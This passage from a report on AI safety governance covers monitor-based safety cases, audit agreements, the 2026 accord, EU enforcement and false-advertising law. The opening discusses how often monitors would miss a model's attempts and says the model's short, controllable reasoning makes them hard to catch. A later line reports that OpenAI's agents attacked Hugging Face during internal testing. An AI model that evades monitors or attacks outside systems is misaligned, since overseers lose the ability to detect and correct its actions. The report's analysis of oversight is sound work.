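Together, these claims make a short safety case, and they depend on one another. If OpenAI's monitors caught only one attempt in ten, they would miss all of 20 attempts about 12% of the time, and OpenAI could sincerely report that there had been none. So Apollo can't do much to confirm the third claim unless the fourth is true. The fourth also looks like the hardest to establish, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become much shorter and the model can control it well.

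OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish an employee's claim, such as that managers ignored a warning, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. This is a clear improvement on METR's pilot, where companies could remove details without readers knowing.

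Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise.

### An accord and common standards

President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

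On paper, the accord described in Business Standard's *US AI accord* has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives the auditor's findings and must ensure that the company fixes any problems. Reporting to directors can put pressure on managers in a way that publishing a blog post can't. But the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method, so two companies could both say they had passed an audit after quite different checks.

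The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Common standards would make audits easier to compare, but they would also let companies decide what auditors look for. Even a correct finding that a company met a weak standard shows very little about safety.

OpenAI's proposals differ on how far governments should go. On 9 September, the company called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), it proposed international technical standards two weeks later but did not intend them as a system of licensing or compulsory testing before release. The two positions are compatible, since each country would decide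 whether to write the standards into its law. But a company can support "mandatory requirements" without agreeing to let anyone stop a release.

The measure that triggers a safety requirement also needs checking. Altman and Brockman's proposal on limiting superintelligence would require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

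The figure depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Unless outsiders can, an auditor could not confirm that a company had stayed below a threshold, let alone that its safeguards were adequate above it.

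### Audits required by law

State bills on AI audits, such as Illinois' SB 315, raise the question of who should choose and pay the auditor, since a law can take those choices away from companies. Evidence from pollution audits suggests that the answer matters a lot. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much came from the choice of auditor alone. The results of AI audits would also be harder to recheck, because no instrument measures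 alignment directly.

The European Union has gone further than the accord. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. It can also fine companies, including for supplying misleading information, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

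Companies still do much of the checking under this system. One of Alfour's commenters points out that the code of practice accompanying the EU Act calls for outside evaluations of the most serious risks, but the company arranges them. Unreleased models are another difficulty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Act and California's law, applies to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

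The American government can also stop a release, though not through an independent audit. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Such an order protects the public if the government's reasons are good, but outsiders can't easily judge them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. A company that passes a test under private rules can tell customers that the government has reviewed its model, but the customers won't know what the review covered.

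### When a safety claim breaks the law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. As with washing, true statements can count if they create a false belief.

A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text. A safety claim could fail in the same way. A company that found no deception in 1,000 test questions could report that result, but without other evidence it could not claim that its model never deceives users.

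Investors have similar protection. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. Those cases, like Workado's, concerned what a product could do at the time. Proving that a claim about future systems was false would be much harder, since no court can test whether an alignment technique will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. A court could still ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim.

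The law treats vague praise more leniently than figures. Courts generally regard "the most aligned model in the world" as puffery, unless the context makes it sound like the result of a measurement. "Our model took unauthorised actions in 3% of tests" is a factual claim that someone can check and sue over. Heavier penalties for false claims could lead a cautious legal department to delete the figure and publish only the slogan. A law that also required companies to publish their test results would prevent this.
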